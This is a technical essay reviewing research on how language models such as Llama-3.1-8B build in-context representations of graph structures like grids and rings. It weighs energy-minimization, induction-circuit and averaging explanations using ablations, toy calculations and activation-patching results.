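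Energy can fall even if nothing in the model is minimizing it. Heat spreading through a metal bar also lowers a Dirichlet energy, without any optimization procedure. Similarly, if four words on the ring start with equidistant vectors, adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors lowers the energy share from 0.667 to its minimum of 0.5 in a single step, although the procedure never computes an energy. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about attention, repeated averaging of this general kind lowers the energy without reaching zero.

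The energy formula uses the true graph, which is available to the researcher but not to the model. At most, the model could lower an energy defined by the word pairs it has read so far.

Park and colleagues' best evidence for the stronger hypothesis is that, in every model and task they plotted, the energy reached its minimum before accuracy began to improve. We would expect this order if the model first found the structure and then used it. But we would also expect it if one process lowered the energy early in the prompt and a different, slower one improved the predictions, so the timing can't distinguish between these explanations.

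Some results conflict even with the formal hypothesis if it is taken as a general rule. OLMo 2's representations lost their fit to the 16-word line as the prompt went on. In the weekday experiment, the first two components still reflected the calendar order. They would have reflected the new ring if the vectors as a whole had minimized its energy. The evidence supports a common tendency for energy to fall, but it gives little reason to believe that the models perform an internal search.

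### The bend in the accuracy curve

Park and colleagues located the bend in rule-following accuracy by fitting one straight line to the slow phase and another to the steep phase, again with context length on a logarithmic scale. They took the point where the lines meet as the transition. On *m*-by-*m* grids, the transition came later as *m* grew, following a power law, c·mᵅ. Hexagonal lattices showed a similar trend.

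To rule out simple memorization, they compared Llama with an imaginary model that gives a correct prediction as soon as the required word has appeared in the prompt. If each of *n* words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has appeared after *l* steps is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

With 25 words, a perfect memory that switches on once a word has appeared would be 64 per cent accurate after 25 steps, or 26 per cent if the word must have appeared twice. Neither prediction matched Llama's accuracy curve on a 25-word grid or a 50-word ring, and on the hexagonal lattices Llama was generally less accurate than both. These results rule out such a memory, but a copying mechanism that strengthens with each repetition could still produce a slower curve.

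Park and colleagues suggest that the bend may resemble percolation. In bond percolation, edges are added to a set of unconnected points. The points form only small clusters at first, but a large connected cluster emerges once the number of edges passes a critical value. This relates to energy because a graph in separate pieces has uninformative layouts with zero energy. If the context contains only the pairs A–B and C–D, the model can put A with B and C with D at zero energy. A PCA plot would then show which piece each word belongs to, but nothing about the ring. On this view, the graph becomes visible and accuracy starts to climb once the pieces join up.

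The paper calls the analogy to percolation loose. Its graphs are small, which blurs any transition, and a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least a hundred. The analogy has another problem on the grid, where a random walk's path connects every word it visits and so never leaves separate pieces to be joined. Percolation is a better match for the ring, where the prompt consists of randomly drawn pairs.

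The power law may also have simpler explanations. An *m*-by-*m* grid has 2m(m − 1) edges, which is 24 for *m* = 4 and 180 for *m* = 10. Any learner that has to see each edge a few times will need a context that grows at least roughly as *m*². The logarithmic axis may also account for some of the bend, since accuracy that rose linearly with context length would look flat and then steep on it.

### What flat plots leave out

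A clear grid in a plot can coexist with a poor overall fit. Suppose a perfect four-by-four grid accounts for a fifth of the total squared distance between the words, and the rest has nothing to do with the graph and is spread evenly over many directions. PCA would put the grid in the first two components, and the plot would look perfect. But the energy share over all directions would be

0.2 × 0.0375 + 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.17,

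close to the 0.2 of words with no structure at all.

A plot of two components may also miss structure, as the weekdays showed. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) had a model read walks that mixed two competing graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the vectors encoded both graphs at once, in orthogonal subspaces. Anyone who looked at only one subspace would conclude that the model had settled on one graph.

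The grid doesn't always appear in the same plane. The blogger jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, ran the four-by-four experiment on Llama-3.1-8B ten times with the same words in the same places, and found the grid in nearly the same plane each time. With the same words in new places, the planes were barely aligned. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that the model fills a stored grid with words. If one fixed direction represented rows and another represented columns, every arrangement should appear in the same plane. However, a stored grid could still lie in less prominent directions, which these plots leave out. The result also comes from an informal replication on a single model, so it needs repeating.

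### What averages leave out

Every measure so far uses mean token representations, which don't show how much a word's vectors vary. These means can come from just a few vectors. jackransome averaged only the last four occurrences of each word, instead of all its occurrences in the last 50 tokens, and still found the grid, with more stable plots.

A model could compute such averages itself. An attention head that gave equal weight to every earlier "apple" would output the average of their values, but none of the experiments described so far shows a head doing this. When Park and colleagues moved a single vector to another word's average coordinates, the predictions largely followed. This shows that later layers respond to that position, but not that the model had computed the average itself.

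Averaging would matter less if all the vectors for a word were nearly the same. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, they converge on a single point as the context grows. But the theory assumes a particular form of attention instead of deriving it, and vectors from an actual model look different. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* plots the individual vectors from the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk, in the same plane as the means. Even this late in the prompt, the vectors for one word form separate clusters, each shifted towards the word that came before. Those for "math" after "plane" tend to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and those for "math" after "egg" lie between "egg" and "math". The single point for "math" in the famous picture is the average of these clusters.

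## How recalled word pairs and mixed neighbours explain the results

The clusters for "math" are part of Arditi's argument, in the same post for the 2026 ICLR Blogposts track, that the whole result has a simple cause. On this account, Llama predicts valid next words by recalling pairs of words from earlier in the prompt, as an induction circuit does. Every pair in a walk is an edge of the grid, so a recalled pair always gives a valid step. The grid in the plots would then be a byproduct of the circuit's previous-token heads. These heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and on a walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Apple's vector, averaged over many occurrences, therefore contains some information about each of its neighbours, and this mixing moves the vectors of neighbouring words closer together.

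Park and colleagues had set copying aside partly because it "would not explain the reorganization of representations". If Arditi is right, copying explains the reorganization too, and Park and colleagues were wrong to propose that the model first arranges its representations and then uses them to predict. The claims about accuracy and geometry still need separate evidence, because the model could predict by recall even if something else produced the grid.

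### Switching heads off

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer. To rank them, Arditi gave the model sequences of 32 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its copy in the first half. Because the sequence repeats after 32 tokens, that token is always 31 places back. A head's previous-token score is its average attention to the token one place back.

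Arditi then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero while the model read walks on the four-by-four grid. The number of heads switched off ranged from 1 to 32, and each accuracy figure averages 16 walks, one from each starting word. For comparison, Arditi switched off 32 heads drawn at random from outside the top 32 of both lists, and repeated this with four different draws.

| Heads switched off | Rule-following accuracy after a long walk |
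|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Guessing alone scores about 0.2, so removing 3 per cent of the heads eliminates most of the accuracy the model gains from the prompt. Without the top induction heads, accuracy is low but keeps rising as the walk continues, whereas it levels off without the top previous-token heads.

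This difference makes sense if the model has many weak induction heads besides the 32 strongest. The weak heads could still recall pairs, but less well. However, every induction head needs information from previous-token heads, so the weak heads can't compensate when that information is missing. Evidence from a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, suggests that such weak heads exist. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five heads that behaved like induction heads accounted for only 60.8 per cent of the model's gain from copying. Freezing the outputs of the group of thirty heads that included these five removed 94.7 per cent of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for comparable random groups. Most of the other heads in the group had almost no effect on their own.

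Results from other models also give some support for the dependence on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight or nine of these heads from each of three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, reduced the completion of repeated patterns to zero or almost zero. However, the models' accuracy was only 1 to 5 per cent before any heads were removed. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent, but removing random heads instead still lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

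Arditi's ablations are therefore good evidence that recall accounts for most of the model's performance on this task. The ICLR Blogposts abstract makes the stronger claim that induction circuits can "fully" explain the performance, which is harder to establish by removing heads. Previous-token heads probably serve many purposes in a language model, so removing 32 of them may harm predictions in ways largely unrelated to recalling pairs. Removing random heads is a weak control for this, since a typical head matters much less. It would help to know how much the same ablation harms a task in which recalling pairs is useless.

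### What happens to the grid

Switching off the top 32 induction heads leaves the grid visible in Arditi's plot of the mean vectors at layer 26, but switching off the top 32 previous-token heads makes the words lose their spatial arrangement. The byproduct account predicts a difference in this direction, though Arditi compared the plots by eye and didn't report a measure of fit such as Dirichlet energy.

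The result for induction heads shows that a model can have the grid and still predict badly, so the grid isn't enough for good predictions. To show that the grid is only a byproduct, we would also want to see a model that predicts well without it. Removing previous-token heads doesn't give us such a model, because it damages both the predictions and the grid. Accuracy may fall because the model can no longer recall the pairs, or because its predictions depended on the grid.

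jackransome tried to separate the two by leaving the heads alone and removing the directions in which the grid lies. Since these directions vary a little between walks, jackransome combined the leading components from ten runs into a three-dimensional subspace. Removing it cut accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect (89.7 per cent). Removing the subspace together with the top two previous-token heads, which jackransome calls copy heads, did more harm than removing either alone. With the top 32 of these heads switched off, accuracy was 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well brought it down to 20 per cent, barely above chance.

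jackransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the predictions. The experiment does show that later computation reads something in those directions. It leaves open whether what it reads is the arrangement of the words or just which word is which, since removing the subspace removes both.

The word "byproduct" is a little too strong for Arditi's own account. An induction head can find bird when apple comes up again because bird's vector carries a trace of apple. So the mixed information has a use, and the circuit may need the same traces that pull the averages into a grid. The overall arrangement, though, may have no use. This would fit Lepori and colleagues' finding that the representations are largely inert in tasks that require more than the next step, although Matsutani and colleagues got models to use them by adding worked demonstrations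 to the prompt.

### One round of mixing on the ring

The four-word ring shows how copying the preceding word can produce a map. Suppose the words start with vectors of length one at right angles to each other,

A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 1, 0), D = (0, 0, 0, 1).

Every pair is then at squared distance 2, and nothing in the vectors reflects the ring. Now add to each vector the mean of its two neighbours' vectors. This is what a previous-token head would contribute on average if it copied the preceding word unchanged, because a walk arrives at A from B and from D equally often. The new vectors are

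A′ = (1, ½, 0, ½), B′ = (½, 1, ½, 0), C′ = (0, ½, 1, ½), D′ = (½, 0, ½, 1).

The neighbours A′ and B′ differ by (½, −½, −½, ½), which has squared length 1. The opposite words A′ and C′ differ by (1, 0, −1, 0), which has squared length 2. All four edges now have squared length 1 and both diagonals have squared length 2, as in a square with sides of length 1. One step of addition has created the ring, which is why the energy share drops straight to its minimum.

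The same method gives a ring when the prompt consists of random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. Only the second word of each pair then follows a neighbour. Whatever precedes the first word is unrelated to that word's place on the ring, so on average it shifts all the words equally and doesn't change the distances between them. The neighbours' contribution is half as large as in a walk, so the squared distance is 1.25 between neighbours and still 2 between opposite words.

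The vectors for single occurrences differ from these averages. A after B and B after A would both have the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). That vector doesn't identify which word came last, so in practice the copy of the previous word must be weaker than the current word's own vector or differ from it in some other way. With a copy at half strength, the occurrences of A form two clusters, one shifted towards B and the other towards D. Their average lies at A's corner of the square, but no individual vector is there. Arditi's plot of single positions shows this pattern.

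### Sixteen random vectors

Arditi's toy model applies this step to the four-by-four grid. Each word gets a random vector with 4,096 components, drawn from a normal distribution. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length, so the starting point is much the same as in the ring example. A PCA plot of the sixteen vectors is a shapeless cloud. Arditi then adds to each vector the mean of its neighbours' vectors,

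ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/dᵢ) Σⱼ eⱼ,

where the sum runs over the neighbours of word *i* and dᵢ is the number of neighbours it has. After this single step, the plot shows a clear grid.

The distances are easy to calculate if the starting vectors have length one and are exactly at right angles. Neighbours on the grid have no neighbours in common, so the squared distance between them falls from 2 to

2 − 1/dᵢ − 1/dⱼ.

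This is 1.17 for a corner word and the word beside it, but 1.5 for two of the four inner words, because each of them takes only a quarter of its added vector from the other. The grid is therefore tighter at its corners than in its middle, like Llama's. Overall, the energy share falls from 0.2 to 0.11, which is still well above the 0.0375 of a perfect flat grid. One step of mixing is enough for a recognizable plot, but it doesn't make the vectors as a whole very grid-like.

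Arditi acknowledges that the toy model is a large simplification. A real attention head transforms what it copies and can write into only a small part of the residual stream. A head on the ring might, for example, write the preceding word into its own directions, at right angles to those for the current word. This would suit an induction circuit, because it would make "preceded by apple" easy to distinguish from "is apple". A and C have the same two neighbours, so on average they would receive the same addition and stay at squared distance 2. A and B would receive different additions and move apart, to squared distance 3. Neighbours would then be further apart than opposite words, and the energy share would rise to 0.75.

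So a grid requires heads that copy the preceding word, and the copy has to point at least partly in the same direction as that word's own vector. The clusters for "math" in Arditi's plot suggest that this is true in Llama. But the plot shows only the plane in which the averages form the grid, which is where one would most expect to see such an overlap. Comparing the outputs of the strongest previous-token heads with the vectors of the words they copy would be a more direct test.

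### Averaging over the context

Yang and colleagues proposed a more general theory of mixing in July 2025, months before Arditi's post. Two of the three, Yang and Tanaka, had also worked on the original graph-tracing paper. According to their theory, two processes produce the geometry, one as the prompt gets longer and the other from layer to layer.

The process along the prompt concerns a single layer. Suppose that the vectors for each word *x* settle towards a fixed vector z_x, so that at position *k* in the prompt the vector lies within γ/√k of it, for some constant γ. The prompt then has to become four times as long to halve the permitted distance. Suppose also that an attention head at word *x* attends only to words in some set f(x), such as the neighbours of *x*, and divides its attention among them in proportion to how often each has appeared. The head must not concentrate too heavily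 on the start of the prompt either. The first theorem states that the head's outputs for *x* also settle towards a fixed vector, with a probability of at least 0.999 over random walks. That vector is

z′_x = Σ π_y z_y / Σ π_y,

where both sums run over the words *y* in f(x), and π_y is the share of its steps that a long walk spends at *y*. In other words, attention over a long, noisy sequence comes to act like a simple averaging rule on one vector per word.

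To model the process across layers, Yang and colleagues assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four patterns. At word *x*, attention can go to earlier occurrences of *x*, to occurrences of its neighbours, to all words equally or to the first token of the prompt. The last two patterns add the same vector to every word, so they don't affect the differences between words. Apart from that shared vector, each word's new vector is a weighted combination of its old one and an average of its neighbours' vectors, and the next layer repeats this mixing on the result.

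Repeated averaging makes patterns that vary smoothly over the graph relatively stronger. On the ring, compare the smooth pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which is one axis of the square, with the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose each layer keeps a word's vector in the residual stream, then adds 0.3 times the average of its earlier occurrences and 0.2 times the average of its neighbours. In the smooth pattern, each word's neighbours average to zero, so the layer multiplies the pattern by 1.3. In the alternating pattern, each word's neighbours have the opposite sign, so the layer multiplies the pattern by 1.1. After ten layers, the size of the alternating pattern relative to the smooth one is less than a fifth of what it was at the start.

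The second theorem says that this continues until nothing else is left. Divide the patterns over the graph, other than the constant one that PCA removes, into a leading group and the rest. With probability at least 0.99,

lim_{L→∞} lim_{n→∞} (size of the rest) / (size of the leading group) = 0,

where *n* is the length of the prompt and *L* is the number of layers. The proof allows an MLP or another operation on individual vectors between the attention steps, as long as it doesn't enlarge the remaining patterns so much that it cancels the effect of the averaging.

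The theorem ranks patterns by how strongly they respond to averaging, regardless of sign, so the top-ranked patterns needn't be smooth. If a layer gave a word's own vector little weight and its neighbours a lot, the alternating pattern on the ring would flip sign at each layer and grow faster than the smooth ones. The words would end up in two groups, A with C and B with D. The main version of the theory leaves out the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out this outcome. Yang and colleagues add the residual stream in an appendix and note that it slows the convergence. Adding it also supports their explanation, because each word then keeps enough of its own vector for smooth patterns to dominate.

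### Checking the theory against Llama

The theory doesn't explain why attention has the assumed form. Yang and colleagues say they aim only to show what follows from this assumption. To check it, they measured where Llama-3.1-8B's attention goes and found that over 72 per cent went to earlier occurrences of the current word, to its neighbours or to the first token.

This is weaker support than it may appear, because attention to the first token counts towards the total but contributes nothing to the geometry, and language models often attend heavily to that token. The check also covers only which words receive attention, whereas the first theorem requires the attention each word receives to follow its frequency.

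That requirement excludes the heads in Arditi's explanation. However long the prompt is, a previous-token head at "math" gives all its attention to the neighbour that came just before. Its output at "math" never settles, so the clusters for "math" needn't merge. On the grid, even an ideal induction head fails the requirement. For example, a word on the side of the grid may have a corner word, another side word and an inner word as neighbours. The walk moves to each of them equally often, so a head that attends to whatever followed the word earlier gives each a third of its attention. The theorem requires shares of two, three and four ninths respectively, to match how often the walk visits them. Equal shares would still favour smooth patterns, so the general idea still holds, but the theorem as stated doesn't apply to the best-known candidates for producing the effect.

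Yang and colleagues calculated the two leading smooth patterns predicted for the grid. When plotted, these look very similar to the principal components of Llama's vectors after about 2,400 words. Across the layers, the energy of the vectors fell overall, but it rose along the smoothest patterns once the researchers had rescaled the vectors to a constant overall size. They therefore argue that the averaging causes the energy to fall, whereas Park and colleagues suggested that lower energy was the goal of a hidden optimization.

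They also use the theory to explain why the original meanings disappear from the plots. Words are placed on the grid at random, so their original meanings form mostly rough patterns across it, and averaging suppresses these patterns until the old meaning is "effectively erased". The weekday experiment doesn't fit this explanation easily. The calendar circle is a rough pattern on the shuffled ring, yet it still fills the first two components at layer 21. The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so a strong pattern could survive 21 of them without contradicting it, but then we can't use the theorem to predict which meanings will fade in an actual model.

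The theory also predicts that models should be robust to errors in the prompt, because occasional wrong steps create rough patterns. Yang and colleagues tested this using walks with a 1 per cent chance of jumping to a random word at each step. They counted the invalid steps among the last 500, both in the prompt and in the model's predictions. The rate in the prompt stayed constant, while the model's errors gradually disappeared.

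Recall of pairs would produce the same result. On a four-by-four grid, a walk of 1,400 words with this much noise contains about 14 jumps, spread over more than 200 possible invalid pairs, so few of those pairs occur even twice. Each valid pair occurs nearly thirty times in each order. An induction circuit that favours the more frequent continuation would filter out almost all the errors, even if the representations weren't smoothed. The experiment confirms a prediction of the theory but doesn't distinguish the theory from Arditi's account.

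### Why the grid appears late

Neither explanation fully accounts for how late the grid appears, a problem Arditi raises. In the published plots, the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so if mixing were the only cause, the grid should appear early.

Sampling noise can explain little of the delay. When a word has occurred only a few times, it may by chance have mostly followed one neighbour, which would distort its average. But Park and colleagues pooled sixteen walks, so even the first fifty words of each walk together contain about 33 occurrences of every corner word and 67 of every inner word. They also averaged over only the latest fifty words of each walk, so the averages after 1,400 words use no more data than those after 200.

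Part of the answer may be that the grid forms earlier than it appears to. By Park and colleagues' measure, the energy on the sixteen-word grid reaches its minimum within a few dozen words. Neighbours may therefore move together early, as mixing predicts, while larger differences between the words hide the grid in a plot of the first two components. Confirming this would require a normalized measure of energy.

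In Yang and colleagues' theory, the vectors approach their final positions only as the prompt grows, which could explain the gradual improvement. The theory's upper limit on the error falls by a factor of about 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 words, but we can't use that limit to predict when the grid will become visible. Some of the error is also random variation between walks, which pooling sixteen of them should largely remove.

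A bigger gap is that the theory assumes heads attend to the right neighbours from the beginning. In a real prompt, a head cannot find apple's neighbours until the walk has shown them. If attention to neighbours strengthens as pairs recur, later layers would mix in more of the neighbours' vectors, and the grid would become clearer as the context grows. Neither Arditi nor Yang and colleagues derive or measure this growth in attention. Tracking both the attention at each layer and the energy share as the prompt lengthens would show whether the two rise and fall together.

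The theory removes some of the toy model's other simplifications. It covers many layers and allows for MLPs, while Arditi's toy model uses a single step on static vectors. But in the residual stream, the theory still adds the neighbours' vectors without transforming them, as the toy model does, so it doesn't explain why the copied information should line up with the words' own directions.

Arditi also limits the conclusion to the four-by-four grid, where recalling pairs is enough to predict the next word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that recall alone would have blended two competing graphs into one geometry, and Yin and Steinhardt's results on few-shot learning suggest that other tasks rely on other heads. But harder sequences may not require a completely different mechanism. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task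 in which the word that follows another depends on the wider context, so a simple table of pairs would fail. In the Qwen2.5 models studied, some heads gather information about the preceding several tokens, which induction heads can then use to find an earlier occurrence of the current token with a matching history. Ablations confirmed that the induction heads depend on these other heads to learn in context.

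## Whether the model infers more than word pairs

A learner that only recalls word pairs and one that has inferred the grid make mostly the same predictions, but they differ on steps the prompt has not yet shown. Suppose four words sit at the corners of one square of the grid, and the walk has so far followed three of the square's sides. A learner that has inferred the grid and knows where the four words lie on it can predict a step along the fourth side, while one that only recalls pairs has no reason to. If Llama never predicts such steps, its predictions give us no evidence that it has inferred the grid.

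Three steps in a row aren't enough to infer an unseen edge, because they might run in a straight line. The learner also needs other steps that establish where the words are on the grid. On a four-by-four grid, it eventually has enough information, since after it has seen any 23 of the 24 edges, only one further edge can complete the grid. A learner that has noticed that a walk can cross every edge in both directions can also make a more modest inference, expecting apple after bird once it has seen bird after apple. A plain induction circuit can't make this inference, because it retrieves only what followed the current word.

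The long prompts that produce the clearest pictures can't test whether the model infers more than word pairs. After 1,400 words, the walk has crossed each edge nearly sixty times, so the model could find every valid next step by recalling pairs it has seen. Keeping the walk off one edge doesn't help either. A walk of that length visits an inner word about 117 times. If the word really had four neighbours, the chance of never moving to a particular one of them would be (3/4)¹¹⁷, which is far less than one in a trillion, so a good learner would conclude that the edge doesn't exist.

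The test therefore has to come early, when a word has occurred only a few times and a step may still be missing by chance. A larger graph makes this early period longer. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 edges, so a walk of 180 steps crosses each edge once on average but misses many. The researcher could then compare the probability the model gives to an uncrossed edge with the probability it gives to a pair of words that are equally far apart on the walk so far but are not neighbours on the grid.

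### Falling short of a perfect memory

Park and colleagues tried to rule out copying in a different way, by comparing Llama with the perfect memories described earlier. Let p₁ be the chance that one of *n* equally likely words has appeared at least once in a context of *l* words. For the memory that needs two appearances, the chance is

p₂ = p₁ − l · (1/n) · ((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹,

where the subtracted term is the chance of exactly one appearance. With 25 words and a context of 50, p₁ is 0.87 and p₂ is 0.60. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve, and Park and colleagues concluded that something more interesting than copying was probably going on.

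But a learner that infers should do at least as well as a perfect memory, since it has the same information and can also fill in gaps. Accuracy above the perfect-memory curves would therefore be evidence of inference. If the model relies on recall, accuracy below them shows only that its recall is imperfect.

Imperfect recall can also produce the slow and steep phases of Llama's curve. Suppose that after a word has appeared *k* times, recall puts a total probability of k/(k + 5) on its neighbours. This probability is 0.17 after one appearance and 0.80 after twenty. The table compares this weak memory with the perfect ones for 25 words, taking *k* to be the average number of appearances, *l*/25.

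| Words of context | Perfect memory, one appearance | Perfect memory, two appearances | Weak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 125 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The function k/(k + 5) is exactly an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of context length. It looks nearly flat at first and then climbs, even though the memory works the same way throughout. The number 5 is arbitrary, and nobody has shown that Llama follows this formula, but the example shows that a bend on a logarithmic axis can appear even if there is no moment when the model grasps the graph.

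Rule-following accuracy is also too lenient here. A model that always predicts bird after apple gets a perfect score, so inferring apple's other neighbours would not raise its score. A stricter measure would compare the model's probabilities with an even spread over all valid next words. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure for artificial languages, taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. On the four-word ring, the model that always predicts bird after apple would score 0.5, where 0 is perfect.

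The copying formulas also assume independent draws, which describes a walk poorly because a walk often steps straight back to the word it just left. On a four-by-four grid, the third word is the same as the first about a third of the time, whereas the third of three independent draws from sixteen words would repeat an earlier one only 12 per cent of the time. In the ring prompts, the formulas also overestimate how well copying would work because the second word of a pair comes just before an unrelated pair, so recalling what followed it usually gives an invalid step.

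Kapl and colleagues avoid these problems by taking their reference lines from the walks. They trained language models of up to 3 billion parameters, some of which gain depth during training by duplicating layers, while others apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They then gave the models walks on three-by-three and four-by-four grids, with a new arrangement of words in each of 200 trials. One reference line shows the share of positions where the current word has had a successor earlier in the prompt, and the other requires two earlier successors. They say the lines mark when copying becomes possible and state explicitly that the lines are not upper limits on what a model can learn about the graph.

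### A penalty for complicated graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues approached the question by giving Llama-3.1-8B two graphs at once. One was the usual four-by-four grid and the other a ring of sixteen words. They built prompts from segments of 100 words, each taken from a walk on the ring with probability ρ and otherwise from a walk on the grid. They then fitted a formula that treats the model as if it started out sceptical of each graph and gradually came to believe in it:

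accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) σ(b + γM¹⁻ᵅ).

Here p₀ is the accuracy before the change, q is the accuracy after it, and σ maps its argument to a number between 0 and 1. M is the expected number of words from the graph in question, so for the ring it is ρ times the length of the prompt. The constant γ describes how quickly evidence builds up, and α describes how much its returns diminish. The lower the starting bias *b*, the more evidence it takes to move the accuracy from p₀ towards q.

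Kowalyshyn and colleagues assumed that this bias depends on how complicated the graph is, b = b₀ − λC, where C is the number of edges times the bits needed to name one of the words. C is 24 × 4 = 96 bits for the grid and 16 × 4 = 64 bits for the ring. The fitted λ was positive, so the model needed more evidence for the grid. They take this as a sign that the model makes inferences about whole structures, because they expect induction heads to accumulate transitions in the same way on any graph, which would make λ roughly zero.

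Two graphs can't test this idea, however. The fit involves two biases, one for the grid and one for the ring, and the formula for the bias has two free constants. Any pair of biases therefore fits it perfectly, with

λ = (b_ring − b_grid)/32.

The penalty is just the difference between the two biases, rescaled. Any quantity that is larger for the grid than for the ring would work equally well as a measure of "complexity", including the average number of neighbours, which is three on the grid and two on the ring. Testing whether description length is the relevant measure would require several more graphs, preferably including some with the same number of edges but different shapes.

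Recall of word pairs may also differ between the two graphs. The ring has 32 ordered pairs of neighbours and the grid has 48, so in walks of equal length, each pair on the ring appears 1.5 times as often as each pair on the grid. If repetition strengthens recall, Llama should learn the ring sooner even without a bias toward simple graphs. The difference in repetition could also explain why the formula fitted better with a separate rate of evidence for each graph than with a shared rate.

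Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report that the transition for the grid came later as the share of ring segments grew, and they argue that simple copying can't explain this. But a prompt that is half ring contains only half as many grid steps as an all-grid prompt of the same length, so a copying model would need about twice as much text to get the same number of examples of each grid pair. Their formula includes this delay through the factor ρ.

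The fit also has a technical limitation, which the paper acknowledges. In one of the two vocabulary conditions, the estimate of b₀ stopped at −15, the lowest value the search allowed. The true optimum was lower, so the estimated penalty may be too small.

### Two graphs in one set of vectors

Besides the behavioural fit, Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured the normalized Dirichlet energy of the mean vectors at layer 26, which is the energy of the edges divided by the spread of the words around their mean. A sixteen-word ring would score 1.07 if its words were all equally far apart and 0.08 if they formed a perfect flat circle. They predicted that the score would fall as the model learned the graph, but it went from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 after 1,400 words.

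The paper states that the geometry and the accuracy "move together", but the energy rose, whereas a better fit would have lowered it. The rise is smaller than the stated uncertainty, so the energy may not have changed. The plot of the first two components shows a clear ring by the end. A plot can be clear even when the overall fit is poor, as explained earlier, but in that case the plot is the only evidence that the fit improved.

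The paper's most striking claim is that the vectors hold both graphs at once in perpendicular subspaces, whereas recall alone would have blended them. The published figure overlays the grid's edges and then the ring's edges on the same two-dimensional plots, so it doesn't show separate planes. The paper lists measuring the angles between the subspaces as a next step, so for now "perpendicular" only describes what the plots suggest.

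Even if confirmed, a result of this kind would be consistent with simple mixing of neighbours. Suppose that the two graphs arrange the same sixteen words in unrelated ways, and that a layer adds to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, half from the grid and half from the ring. The smoothest patterns on either graph then grow by a factor of about 1.4, while a typical pattern shrinks to about 0.9 of its size, so both graphs stand out. The smooth patterns of one graph are also nearly at right angles to those of the other, as unrelated patterns over sixteen words usually are. Mixing neighbours can therefore produce two recognizable maps without a separate mechanism to keep them apart.

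Such plots show quite varied shapes. In a March 2026 replication, jackransome gave Llama walks on several graphs beyond the usual ones. The model learned to predict neighbours on them, and PCA recovered their layouts, one of which looked like a flat view of a three-dimensional object. Mixing neighbours would produce such a layout for any connected graph, whereas a learner that chose from a small set of familiar shapes would need that set to include each of these graphs. The result slightly favours mixing, the simpler account, but doesn't count against a learner that can represent graphs in general.

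### Swapping vectors between prompts

Kowalyshyn and colleagues intervened on the activations to test whether the model uses its representation of the graph, which plots can't show. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with a 1,400-word walk on the grid and a 1,400-word walk on the ring, both ending in the same word. Using a method called activation patching, they ran the ring prompt but replaced the last word's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the grid prompt. They then calculated the average logit of the last word's neighbours on the grid minus the average logit of its neighbours on the ring. They rescaled this difference so that 0 means the swap had no effect and 1 means the predictions favoured the grid as strongly as in the grid prompt.

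The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The high values in late layers are unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction from the last word's vector and has almost finished doing so by layer 30. Swapping the vector at that point amounts to swapping the prediction, and it would have much the same effect if an induction circuit had retrieved the grid's word pairs a few layers earlier.

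To exclude such replay, the researchers looked separately at "held-out" edges, where the score rose from −2.8 at layer 16 to 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. But the appendix defines an edge as held out if it was missing from the ring prompt. The swapped vector comes from the grid prompt, where the walk crossed each edge many times. The vector can carry those recalled pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model predicts an unseen edge. To test that, the researchers would have to keep the edge out of both prompts.

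In a second intervention, steering, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used one vector for all prompts. They averaged the last word's vectors over 1,000 grid prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ring prompts, then added multiples of the difference between the two averages to the last word's vector in new ring prompts. The table gives the average effect over layers 20 to 28, on the same scale as the patching results. As controls, they used a random vector of the same length and a vector computed after shuffling the labels "grid" and "ring".

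| Multiple of the vector added | Grid minus ring | Random vector | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The controls show that this direction is special, and a single vector is too crude to encode every word's neighbours. This result is therefore better evidence than patching that the activations contain some general signal of which graph the model is reading. The signal is weak at its natural size. Adding the difference once recovers less than a tenth of the contrast between the prompts, and adding five times the difference recovers 0.449.

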